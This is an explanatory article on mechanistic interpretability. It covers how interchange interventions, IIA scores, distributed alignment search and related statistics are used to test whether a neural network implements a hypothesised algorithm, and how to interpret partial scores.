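# What partial or failed alignment between a high-level model and a neural network means

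## Interchange tests and the five explanations of a low score

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers, called activations, through layers of simple units called neurons. Anyone with access to the network can read the activations at every step, but they do not directly show what procedure the network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that procedure. In one of its standard methods, a researcher guesses at the procedure by writing down an algorithm that would solve the task, then checks whether the network's internal computation matches it.

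A network's answers alone don't show which algorithm it uses. A network that adds three numbers might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first, or use some other method, and the sums would be the same. To test whether it uses a particular algorithm, researchers change something inside the network partway through the computation and compare the result with the algorithm's output after the corresponding change.

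### The interchange intervention

For this comparison, the hypothesised algorithm takes the form of a causal model, called the high-level model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. Some variables hold the input, some hold the output, and the intermediate variables between them represent the hypothesis about how the task is done. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value, and the variables downstream are then computed from that value. A neural network is also a causal model, with neurons as variables and weights supplying the mechanisms, so a researcher can intervene on both the algorithm and the network.

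Setting a neuron to an arbitrary number would reveal little, because nobody knows which value of the high-level variable that number represents. An interchange intervention instead uses a value from another run. The input under study is called the base input, and the input that supplies the value is called the source input. An introduction by the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with the addition task, where the high-level model has an intermediate variable S for the sum of the first two numbers. On the base input (1, 3, 5), S is 4 and the output is 9. On the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. Replacing S in the base run with this 9 changes the output to 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher then makes the matching exchange in the network by running the source input, copying the activations from the place that might carry S, and pasting them into the base run. If the network now outputs 14, it has passed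 one test.

A site is a place in the network. It can be a single neuron, a group of neurons at one layer and one token position (a token is a word or piece of a word), or a direction in the space of activations. An alignment pairs each high-level variable with a site, and every test result applies only to the alignment the researcher chose.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of tests that the network passes:

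IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[N(b, s) = H(b, s)]

Here D is the set of base and source pairs (b, s) in the sum. N(b, s) is the network's output on b after the exchange from s, H(b, s) is the high-level model's output after the matching exchange, and 1[…] equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they differ. If IIA is 1 over all possible pairs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment, and one can reason about the high-level model instead of the network. With n inputs there are n² ordered pairs for each variable, so researchers test only a sample of them except on toy tasks.

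### A correct network that fails six tests

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The task is conjunction, so the correct output is True exactly when both inputs are True. The high-level model copies the first input into a variable V1 and the second into V2, then outputs "V1 and V2". The network has two hidden neurons, H1 and H2. With True as 1 and False as 0, H1 computes 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second, and H2 computes 0.05 times the first plus 0.5 times the second. The network adds H1 and H2, subtracts 1, and outputs True if the result is above zero. The alignment pairs V1 with H1 and V2 with H2.

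| Input | H1 | H2 | H1 + H2 − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| True, False | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| False, True | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| False, False | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |

So the network is right on all four inputs. With (False, True) as base and (True, False) as source, an interchange on the first variable changes V1 to True in the high-level model. V2 is still True, so the output should be True. In the network, the same interchange changes H1 to 0.45 while H2 stays at 0.50. The total is −0.05, so the output is False.

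The cause is a small leak from the "wrong" input into each neuron. The two main weights add up to only 0.95, short of the threshold of 1. On the input (True, True), each neuron also receives 0.05 from the wrong input, and these two extras together raise the total above the threshold. An exchange can create a state that no ordinary input produces, in which one or both extras are missing. Two more exchanges of H1 fail for this reason: source (True, True) into base (False, True), and source (True, False) into base (True, True). In both, the total minus the threshold is exactly zero. Three mirror-image exchanges of H2 also fail. Four inputs give 16 ordered pairs for each variable, or 32 tests in all. Six of these fail, so IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

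Four of those six failures are exactly at the threshold of zero, which is counted as False. Counting zero as True would leave only two failures and raise the score to 93.75%. The baseline also matters, because an exchange that had no effect would still pass 24 of the 32 tests.

The researchers then applied one step of a training method that rewards correct outputs after interchange interventions. The weights changed slightly (one went from 0.45 to 0.5012, for instance), and the new network passed all 32 tests. It gave the same answers as before on the four ordinary inputs, so ordinary testing could not distinguish the two networks, even though only the new one implements the algorithm under this alignment.

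### Average agreement and worst-case agreement

Exact abstraction either holds or fails, so interpreting a score of 81.25% requires a definition of approximate abstraction. Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* defines it with three adjustable parts: a measure of how similar two outcomes are, a probability distribution over the interventions, and a statistic that summarizes the similarities as one number. IIA is the case where similarity means that the outputs agree and the statistic is the mean. If a network has an IIA of α, the high-level model is therefore an approximate abstraction of it "on average", to degree α.

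IIA is an average, so it depends on which input pairs are tested. When only H1 is exchanged in the conjunction network, all the tests pass if every base input has False in second place, but half of them fail if every base is (False, True). The network, the hypothesis and the alignment are the same in both cases, so an IIA is incomplete without a description of the pairs tested.

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) first defines approximation by the worst case. It measures the distance between the outcome the high-level model predicts and the outcome the low-level system produces, and takes the maximum over all permitted interventions and input settings. The high-level model is an approximation to within α only if this maximum does not exceed α. If outputs are simply right or wrong, the distance is 0 or 1, so a model that fails one test in a million gets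 the same result as one that fails them all. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern recognise this drawback. Abstractions are often meant to leave out rare boundary cases, as when physicists apply the ideal gas law only to gases in equilibrium, so they also define versions that average over some of the conditions.

The appropriate reading depends on the use. An average is enough for a researcher who wants the gist of a computation, but someone who wants to rely on the algorithm to rule out a dangerous output needs something closer to the worst case, at least on the inputs where that output could occur.

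### How distributed alignment search finds a site

In the conjunction example the sites were single neurons, but a network need not store one variable per neuron. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a second conjunction network, whose hidden layer is the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The network adds its two hidden neurons, subtracts 1.8, and outputs True if the result is above zero. It gets all four inputs right. With (False, True) as the base and (True, True) as the source, the base activations are about (−0.34, 0.94) and the source activations about (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first neuron from source to base gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54. Subtracting 1.8 leaves −0.26, so the network outputs False, but the algorithm predicts True.

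However, if we rotate the activations back by 20 degrees before the exchange, the coordinates equal the inputs, which are (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. Exchanging the first coordinate gives (1, 1), which rotates forward to (0.60, 1.28). The total is now 0.08 and the output is True, as predicted. The network already contained the variable, but in coordinates that each combine both neurons.

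In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The researcher picks a layer and a number of dimensions k, starts from some rotation, and then repeats the following steps over many base and source pairs:

1. Run both inputs through the network up to the chosen layer, and rotate both sets of activations with the current rotation matrix R.
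2. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, and leave the rest alone.
3. Rotate the result back with the inverse of R, and let the network finish its computation from there.
4. Compare the network's output with the high-level model's prediction for the same exchange. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the predicted answer a high probability.
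5. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the loss.

The procedure changes only R and keeps the network's weights and the high-level model fixed, so it looks for a subspace that already plays the variable's role. R is an example of an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the activations so that each variable has its own coordinates. In the basic method, k is chosen by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k as well.

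### Five explanations of a low score

If the best score a search finds is 0.75, the hypothesis itself may be wrong. Wu and colleagues tested Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on a task where it had to say "yes" only if a price fell between two given amounts. They wrote four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly. Two of them check the price against one or both of the limits, and these reached an IIA at or above 0.85, Alpaca's own accuracy on the task. The third computes the midpoint of the range and the price's distance from it, and the fourth treats the range as a single interval variable. The scores for these two peaked at around 0.72, and the researchers judged them inaccurate as descriptions of Alpaca. If the hypothesis is wrong, the researcher has to drop the proposed variables and find a different algorithm.

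A hypothesis can also have the right general structure but variables that are too coarse or too fine. Variables are too coarse when they combine things the network handles separately, and too fine when they separate things it treats alike. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained the small language model GPT-2 on a logic task in which the answer is true if two conditions both hold or a third one does. Starting from a hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer, they found an early site with an IIA of about 0.78. The tests succeeded mostly among inputs where the first two conditions did not both hold. For those inputs the answer equals the third condition, so swapping a site that carries only the third condition has the same effect as swapping the answer. The hypothesis was too coarse because it lacked a separate variable for the first two conditions. An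 example of a variable that is too fine comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, who describes a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. A variable that separates crimson from scarlet draws a distinction that doesn't affect the pecking. In either case, the researcher can keep the algorithm's general structure and split or merge its variables.

Some networks use different mechanisms for different inputs. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10 and tested each possible partial sum as an intermediate variable. In the early layers the three numbers were still separate, and at layer 11 only the complete sum remained. In the layers between, each partial sum was only partly accurate. They took this to mean that a given layer holds different quantities for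 different inputs. On that account, several hypotheses are each true of some inputs but none is true of all, so researchers need to find out which hypothesis covers which inputs.

The whole approach has a harder time with a network that relies on heuristics, rules that are right on only some inputs and help determine the answer without computing the algorithm's intermediate variables. For example, an adding network might use one rule to find the last digit of the answer, another to narrow the answer to a range, and a few more to cover common combinations. Together the rules would give the right sum nearly every time, although no site would hold the sum of the first two numbers. A hypothesis with that variable might still score well above chance, because the rules often agree with it. If the network works this way, testing more compact hypotheses will not help. The most accurate description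 may be a long list of rules, and the researcher has to decide whether such a list is worth having.

Finally, the test may be at fault, in which case the score is little evidence about either the network or the hypothesis. The 2023 paper that introduced DAS describes a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The high-level model had one variable for each pair. When the variables had to sit in separate groups of neurons, a brute-force search reached 0.60, and the neuron-based alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. The learned rotation itself reached up to 1.00, though on the same examples used to train it. A researcher with only the neuron-based results would have rejected a hypothesis that fits. Wu and colleagues warn that in larger models too, a missing alignment may just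 mean that the search failed. A test can also give too high a score. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted alignment map can match any network to any algorithm.

The scores in these cases hardly differ. The wrong hypotheses about Alpaca peaked near 0.72, the good hypothesis with neuron-based sites got 0.73, and the hypothesis with a missing variable got 0.78. The tasks and baselines were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but nobody could have diagnosed the problem from the scores alone. IIA counts every failure equally, regardless of which inputs are involved. Suppose 250 of 1,000 tests fail. The failures might be scattered evenly over all the inputs. Or the inputs might form two equal groups, with every exchange inside a group succeeding and half of the exchanges between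 groups failing. IIA is 0.75 in both cases, but only the second pattern points to a missing distinction. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an analysis is mostly right if 70% of the interventions succeed, or whether the high-level model could still be a completely misleading account of the network.

The leaky conjunction network's score of 81.25% is equally compatible with two diagnoses, even though we know every weight. The first is that its neurons do not implement the algorithm. The second is that the hypothesis was right but the test used the wrong coordinates. A linear map, more general than a rotation, turns the network's two activations back into the two original inputs, and all 32 tests pass if we exchange those coordinates instead of the neurons.

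### The order of the checks

Since the number does not settle the matter, the researcher has to rule out explanations one at a time. A sensible order is:

1. Compare the score with its baseline, its ceiling and its sampling error.
2. Look for a variable that the test missed, by trying other layers, token positions, subspace sizes and training runs.
3. Check whether a flexible alignment map created the score.
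4. Find the inputs on which the tests fail.
5. Use that pattern to decide between a wrong hypothesis and variables of the wrong grain.
6. Test whether different mechanisms serve different inputs.
7. Consider heuristics, once the compact alternatives have failed.

Any change to the high-level model that comes out of this then needs a test on fresh pairs.

One reason to begin at the top of the list is that the first check is mostly arithmetic on results the researcher already has. A new alignment search requires training. For Alpaca, each rotation matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, or 16.8 million entries, and Wu and colleagues ran the search at seven layers with three random starts. Mapping the failures can take even more computation, since the 1,000 possible inputs in the addition task form a million ordered pairs for each hypothesis tested.

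The early checks also prevent errors in the later ones. Li and colleagues first discard the inputs that the network gets wrong, so that ordinary mistakes are not counted as failures of the interpretation. The choice of site also needs an early check, because inputs will still sort into successes and failures at the wrong site, and the pattern may look meaningful even though it reflects the site and not the algorithm. The heuristics explanation comes last because it is the hardest to establish. It implies that a search for a compact algorithm would fail, and a low score is poor evidence of that if the test itself has not been checked.

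## Reading an accuracy score against its baseline, ceiling and sampling error

A network can have a fairly high IIA even if the tested site carries none of the information the hypothesis assigns to it. If an exchange at that site has no effect on the output, the test still counts as a pass whenever the network's ordinary answer was right and the high-level model also predicts no change. In the addition example, the high-level model predicts no change for the base (1, 3, 5) and the source (2, 2, 6), because the first two numbers add up to 4 in both. A pair is informative if the high-level model predicts that the exchange will change the output, so this pair is uninformative.

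### The baseline

Take an IIA of 70% on a test set in which half the pairs are uninformative. If u is the share of uninformative pairs, and A_u and A_i are the pass rates on uninformative and informative pairs, then

IIA = u · A_u + (1 − u) · A_i

If the network passes every uninformative pair, then 0.70 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × A_i, so A_i is 0.40. The network showed the predicted effect in only 40% of the pairs where the hypothesis predicted a visible one.

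Other splits give the same total. For a task with yes/no answers and equal numbers of both kinds of pair, some possibilities are:

| Effect of the exchange | Uninformative pairs passed | Informative pairs passed | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Makes the answer random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always reverses the answer | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Often too weak, never disruptive | 100% | 40% | 70% |
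| Sometimes too weak, sometimes disruptive | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The researcher needs separate pass rates for the informative and uninformative tests. The leaky conjunction network scores 81.25% overall, but it passes 22 of its 24 uninformative tests (92%) and only 4 of the 8 informative ones (50%).

One response is to count only informative pairs, meaning those where the exchange should change the model's answer. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) calls these pairs "impactful" and uses them to calculate success rates for BERT, a language model trained in that study to judge how the meanings of two sentences are related. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) similarly reports how often the answer flips to the predicted one, next to a baseline flip rate.

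But testing only on informative pairs cannot detect an exchange that changes too much. *MIB* (2025), an interpretability benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, includes a task that can. The network answers questions about a city's country, continent or language, and the researcher exchanges one of these attributes. Half the base questions ask about the exchanged attribute, and half ask about another attribute, for which the answer should stay the same. An exchange with no effect would therefore score about 50%, which is the baseline for this task. Copying the whole activation vector, which carries all the attributes, averaged between 45% and 53% across layers, while DAS averaged between 57% and 75%.

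A baseline can also be measured. In the Alpaca study, Wu and colleagues replaced the learned rotation with a random one and measured IIA again. The two high-level models that check the price against a limit scored about 0.50, and the midpoint and interval models scored about 0.60. The network was the same, but the high-level models differ in how often an exchange should change the answer, so each needs its own baseline.

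### The ceiling

If the high-level model always solves the task and the network sometimes gets it wrong, some tests will fail even under the right hypothesis. For Alpaca, the ceiling was therefore about 0.85, its accuracy on the price task. With a floor and a ceiling, a score can go on a common scale:

normalised score = (IIA − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Wu and colleagues coloured their maps of IIA on this scale. Applying it to their best scores for each hypothesis gives:

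| High-level model | Best IIA | Floor | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.14 |
| Checks both limits | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| Distance from the midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Single interval variable | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

On the common scale, the model that checks both limits reaches the ceiling, while the interval model covers less than half the distance from the baseline to the ceiling. This gap is harder to see in the raw scores of 0.86 and 0.72, which look fairly close.

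*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) uses the same formula for probes, which are small models trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. When Garg moved one network to a different data distribution, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The best score possible from the input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the normalised score barely moved, from 0.78 to 0.82. The lower raw score is therefore not good evidence that the internal representation got worse. Probes test what information is present, whereas IIA tests what the network uses, but comparing raw scores across datasets can mislead in both cases.

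Normalisation magnifies errors when the floor and ceiling are close together. For the midpoint model they are only 0.25 apart, so an error of 4 percentage points in the IIA becomes an error of 16 percentage points in the normalised score.

The values above 1 show that the ceiling is not strict either. Wu and colleagues suggest that an exchange sometimes puts the network in a better state than it reached by itself. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) trace much of this kind of excess to how DAS is trained. They compared learned subspaces with whole-state patching, which copies every activation at a site and involves no training. To a first approximation, the effects of orthogonal parts of the activations add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole moves the output by 4 units and a learned part moves it by 6, the remaining part must move it back by 2. The usual cross-entropy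 loss rewards bigger effects, so it tends to select parts that exclude this opposing effect.

They measured accuracy at the last activations before the output, on tasks where the expected answer is always the correct answer for the source input. Whole-state patching on these tasks reproduces the network's accuracy on the source inputs, with medians of 0.93 to 0.97 depending on the model. DAS with the usual loss had medians of 0.96 to 1.00, and DAS trained to match the size of the natural effect had medians of 0.86 to 0.94. A score above the ceiling is therefore no extra evidence for the hypothesis. Whole-state patching is a useful reference on tasks like these, but it cannot serve as a ceiling when the hypothesis requires other variables to stay unchanged. Copying everything should then fail, as it did on the city questions.

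Many researchers, including Li and colleagues, filter out the network's errors instead. *MIB* drops every pair where the network is wrong on the base or the source. Filtering also makes the baseline cleaner, because an exchange with no effect then passes every uninformative pair. If the network were 85% accurate and its errors were independent, about 72% of pairs would remain (0.85 × 0.85).

Filtering also narrows the claim to inputs the network handles correctly and can hide useful evidence. Alpaca's best score for the high-level model that checks both limits rose only from 0.86 to 0.88 on inputs Alpaca answered correctly. On 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong, the best score was still 0.71, and the pattern across sites was similar. Wu and colleagues think Alpaca may use the same mechanism on these inputs and narrowly miss the right answer. A researcher who filters should report how many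 inputs were removed and, if possible, run the test on those too.

### How the choice of interventions defines the claim

IIA depends on the choice of input pairs, as the conjunction network showed, and on the choice of interventions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats a score such as IIA as an estimate of a population average over a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, and the researcher has to state both.

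An experiment on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, shows how much the interventions matter. Asiaee trained a small network to over 98% accuracy and used smaller versions of it as the high-level models. Each version kept some of the 512 units in one hidden layer. A test took two images and exchanged each kept unit's value with probability p. For versions that kept 256 units, the share of tests in which the small and the full network agreed was:

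| How the smaller network was made | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the units that vary least | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units using fitted linear maps | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Remove units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

At p = 0.1 a test exchanges about 26 units, and at p = 0.5 about 128. Someone who reported only the p = 0.1 column could call all three versions faithful, but would probably reject the same networks based on the p = 0.5 column alone. Neither value of p is correct in general. Small exchanges stay closer to states the network reaches in ordinary use, while large ones are a harder test of whether the parts work independently.

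A wrong hypothesis can also score well because of which pairs are tested. Suppose one hypothesis is that a site in the adding network carries the sum of the first two numbers, and another is that it carries the sum of the last two. With (1, 3, 5) as base and (2, 7, 6) as source, the first hypothesis predicts 2 + 7 + 5 = 14 and the second predicts 1 + 7 + 6 = 14. The pair is informative because both predictions differ from the ordinary output of 9, but it cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. A test set made up only of such pairs would give both the same score.

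A false hypothesis can also pass causal scrubbing, a related method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, if the changes it causes in the loss cancel out on average. Causal scrubbing replaces activations with those from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, then checks whether the network's average loss stays the same. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a program that should sum a list of numbers but always gives a total that is 2 too high. The last number in the list is either 1 or −1. To test the false hypothesis that the program ignores this number, scrubbing replaces it with 1 or −1 at random. The error stays at 2 in half the cases, falls to 0 in a quarter and rises to 4 in a quarter. The average is still 2, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score.

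Errors can cancel here because the method compares two averages. IIA would catch this mistake because it compares outputs one pair at a time, and the output changes in half the tests although the hypothesis predicts no change. IIA and causal scrubbing share another limitation, however. If a hypothesis treats a whole stretch of computation as one step, such as "sort the list", any sorting procedure passes equally well. Testing which procedure the network uses requires a high-level model with variables for the intermediate stages.

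### Sampling error

Even with a well-defined population, a test covers only a sample of it. If the researcher fixes the number of independent tests n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that holds whatever the true score is. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured score is within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true one. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. With 1,000 tests, the margin is √(3.69/2,000) = 0.043, or ±4.3 points. Getting it down to ±2 points takes about 4,600 tests. Since each test simply passes or fails, a binomial interval is usually narrower. For an IIA of 70% on 1,000 tests, it is about ±2.8 points.

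The margin is wider for a subset of the pairs. If 500 of the 1,000 pairs are informative, the Hoeffding margin on their pass rate is ±6.1 points. It also helps to check what an error bar represents. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports IIA over 400 held-out pairs with bars of one standard error. At an IIA of 70%, such a bar would be ±2.3 points, about half as wide as a 95% interval.

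These figures all assume independent tests, but interchange experiments often reuse the same inputs. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a study of multimodal language models, includes 384 exchanges from only 16 input pairs, each tested at 24 sites. The Hoeffding margin would be ±7 points if all 384 exchanges were independent, but it is ±34 points if only the 16 pairs are counted. The million ordered pairs that Geiger and colleagues formed for BERT likewise came from 1,000 examples. In such cases, the interval should be calculated by resampling the inputs and keeping all tests that share an input together.

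### Stopping early and looking for failures

Researchers often watch the score as tests come in and stop once it looks clear enough. This invalidates an ordinary 95% interval, whose chance of missing the true score is limited to 5% only at a single planned sample size. Someone who checks the interval 20 times has 20 chances to see it miss the true score, and will tend to stop at a miss if the result is welcome. The checks share data, so the total risk is less than 20 × 5%, but it is no longer limited to 5%.

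A confidence sequence fixes this by using a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true score. In the simplest version Asiaee describes, the interval after n tests uses an error allowance of 6δ/(π²n²) instead of δ. These allowances add up to δ over all possible sample sizes, so the researcher can stop testing at any time. The resulting interval is wider, at ±9.5 points after 1,000 tests compared with ±4.3 for a sample size fixed in advance.

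A second version, based on betting, is much tighter when the results vary little. For each candidate value m of the true score, it starts with a capital of 1 and bets on whether results will fall above or below m. Each result B multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(B − m), where the stake λ depends only on earlier results. If m is the true score, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The interval therefore keeps the values of m whose capital is still below 20.

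On MNIST with p = 0.5, neither the betting version nor the simple version could establish a fidelity of 0.90 for any of the reduced networks. With p = 0.1, establishing 0.90 for the best 256-unit network took 64 tests with the betting version and 1,141 with the simple version. Establishing 0.95 took 252 and 6,888 tests, respectively.

Asiaee also tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Asiaee copied the activations of certain attention heads (components that move information between tokens) from a clean run into a corrupted one and scored how much of the correct behaviour returned. For a set of 13 heads, the score averaged 0.972. With betting, it took 102 tests to establish a recovery of at least 0.90 and 357 to establish at least 0.95. The simple version took 1,875 tests for 0.90 and had not reached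 0.95 after 2,000.

Researchers who find some failures may look for more of the same kind, which biases the average score unless they reweight the results. Suppose one kind of exchange makes up 10% of the intended population and always fails, while all the others pass, so the true score is 90%. The researcher draws 70% of tests from the intended population and aims the other 30% at the failing kind. Failures now make up 37% of the sample, and the raw score is 63%. To correct this, the researcher weights each test by its kind's share of the intended population divided by that kind's share of the sample. A failing test gets a weight of 0.10/0.37 = 0.27 and a passing one gets 0.90/0.63 = 1.43. The weighted score is 0.63 × 1.43 = 0.90, which matches the true score.

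This kind of sampling is good for collecting counterexamples, but it did not make Asiaee's estimates converge faster. In one comparison with five runs per method, a sampler that learned from past failures took a median of 3,800 tests to establish a fidelity of 0.90, while plain random sampling took 1,217. Random sampling also needed fewer tests to show that a poor abstraction scored below 0.70, with a median of 88 compared with 118.

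An interval from any of these methods covers only sampling error. A score can be precise and still come from the wrong site or from uninformative pairs.

### What to report with an IIA

Asiaee recommends stating the two distributions, the score being averaged and a confidence sequence. For interchange interventions, a fuller report would include:

- how the researcher chose the base and source inputs, which variables and sites the tests exchanged, and how many inputs the filter removed
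- the number of informative and uninformative pairs, with the pass rate on each
- the score of an exchange with no effect, and of a random rotation at the same site
- the network's accuracy on the same inputs, and the whole-state score where the expected answer is the source's own
- an interval based on the number of independent inputs, and whether the sample size was fixed in advance
- the weights, if the sampling targeted failures
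- how many sites, hypotheses and training runs the researcher tried, because the best of many scores tends to be too high.

For the 70% example, the result might read: "IIA was 70% ± 4.3 points on 1,000 independent pairs, with the sample size fixed in advance, after removing the 8% of inputs the network gets wrong. All 500 uninformative pairs passed, and 200 of the 500 informative pairs passed (40% ± 6.1 points). The baseline with no effect is 50%." The 70% score is clearly above the baseline and far below the ceiling of 100%, so there is a real partial alignment to explain.

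## When the test misses a variable the network does use

An IIA of 70% belongs to one site and one search, so it may understate how well the hypothesis fits. If the variable sits elsewhere, or the exchange moves only part of it, the test will fail on a network that does use it. Seven causes account for most of these false failures:

| Cause | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong layer or token | The score varies sharply between neighbouring sites, or peaks at the edge of the tested range | Test every layer, and every token where the variable could be available |
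| Subspace too small | The score keeps rising with the number of dimensions | Add dimensions until it levels off |
| Poor convergence | Random starts disagree, and the fit is bad even on training pairs | Train longer, add starts, or try a method without training |
| Non-linear encoding | A non-linear probe recovers the variable, but linear exchanges fail at every size | Work out the encoding and design an exchange for it |
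| Copies at several sites | Each exchange moves the output part of the way | Exchange the sites together |
| Compensating components | Later components push back against the exchange | Hold them at their base values, or exchange in small steps |
| Unnatural activations | Exchanged activations lie further from natural ones than natural ones lie from each other | Penalise that distance, and look for unusual activity in later layers |

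### Site, size and convergence

A network may represent a variable for only part of its computation. In the three-number addition network, Pîslar and colleagues used DAS to locate each separate number at every layer up to the fourth, but only the complete sum was left at layer 11. Someone who tested only layer 11 would wrongly conclude that the network never represents the separate numbers. Subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions gave similar results, so size was probably not a problem there, but a subspace can be too small in other cases. If a network stores three values as the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the differences between them span two dimensions, so a one-dimensional exchange cannot carry them all.

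The search method can matter as much as the site. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, tested Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 26 layers, on multiple-choice questions from the *MIB* benchmark. Their high-level model finds the position of the right answer, called the answer pointer, and then outputs the letter at that position. For the answer pointer, four searches gave these averages over five runs:

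| Search | IIA | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PLOT over groups of neurons in all layers at once | 0.43 | 113 |
| PLOT, choosing a layer first and then neurons | 0.76 | 49 |
| PLOT to choose a layer, then DAS | 0.88 | 25 |
| DAS at every layer | 0.92 | 510 |

The network and the hypothesis are the same in every row. The score of 0.43 also has a standard deviation of 0.34 between runs, which is a reason to suspect the search. Chang and colleagues list the layers for only one run, in which this search selected layer 5 and the other three selected layer 17.

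PLOT avoids training a rotation at every site by comparing the effects of exchanges:

1. For many base and source pairs, exchange each high-level variable in the algorithm and record how the output changes. Do the same for each candidate site in the network.
2. Match variables to sites with similar effects. The method uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move weight from one collection of points to another. A looser version lets irrelevant sites receive almost no weight.
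3. On separate pairs, choose how many of the matched sites to exchange and how strongly.
4. Measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the earlier steps.

PLOT needs no gradient descent, so it also provides a check on DAS when DAS may have converged badly. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, PLOT reached an IIA of 0.993 in 4 seconds, while DAS reached 0.997 in 184 seconds.

### Encodings that no rotation can separate

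DAS assumes that a variable occupies its own directions once the activations are suitably rotated. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) describe a different arrangement, which they call an onion representation. Several items share the same subspace, each at a different order of magnitude, and any direction carries information about more than one item.

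Suppose a network stores two digits a and b in one dimension, as the number 10a + b. The value is 47 for the base input and 82 for the source input. Exchanging only a should give 87, but copying the coordinate gives 82, which changes both digits. A rotation cannot separate the digits because there is only one direction. An exchange that first decodes the two digits would work, but it should follow from a specific hypothesis about the encoding, since a sufficiently powerful map could produce a high score by itself.

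### A variable with two copies

Suppose a network answers yes or no depending on one variable, and sites A and B each hold a copy of it. Each copy contributes +1 to the total for yes and −1 for no. The network outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. The base has the value no, and the source has the value yes:

| Exchange | A | B | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 | no |
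| A only | +1 | −1 | 0 | no (tie) |
| B only | −1 | +1 | 0 | no (tie) |
| A and B | +1 | +1 | +2 | yes |

The high-level model predicts yes, so both single exchanges fail even though the network relies only on this variable. A single exchange from yes to no passes because a tie counts as no. With equal numbers of yes and no inputs, half the pairs are uninformative and pass, and another quarter pass because of the tie rule, so IIA is 75%. If the network instead kept its original answer in a tie, IIA would be 50%, the same as for a site with no effect.

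Exchanging A moves the total by 2 in every informative pair, half the distance of 4 between the two answers, while exchanging an unused site does not change it. Recording the change in the network's output scores, as well as whether the answer flipped, therefore helps distinguish these cases.

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) discusses a related problem that philosophers call overdetermination. Two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. Taking away one rock changes nothing, so testing one cause at a time finds no cause. Similarly, if a network outputs yes when either A or B is yes, exchanging one site can change the output from no to yes, but not from yes to no when both are yes. Mueller therefore recommends testing both directions and testing sets of components. Because there are too many sets to try them all, he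 suggests a greedy search that adds one component at a time. He also notes that nobody had yet demonstrated such simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. Components with similar roles usually add their effects together, so each has some detectable effect.

### Components that compensate

Sometimes a second component makes up for the loss of the first. GPT-2 small has three attention heads that help it complete the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the margin between the two names from 2.57 to only 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

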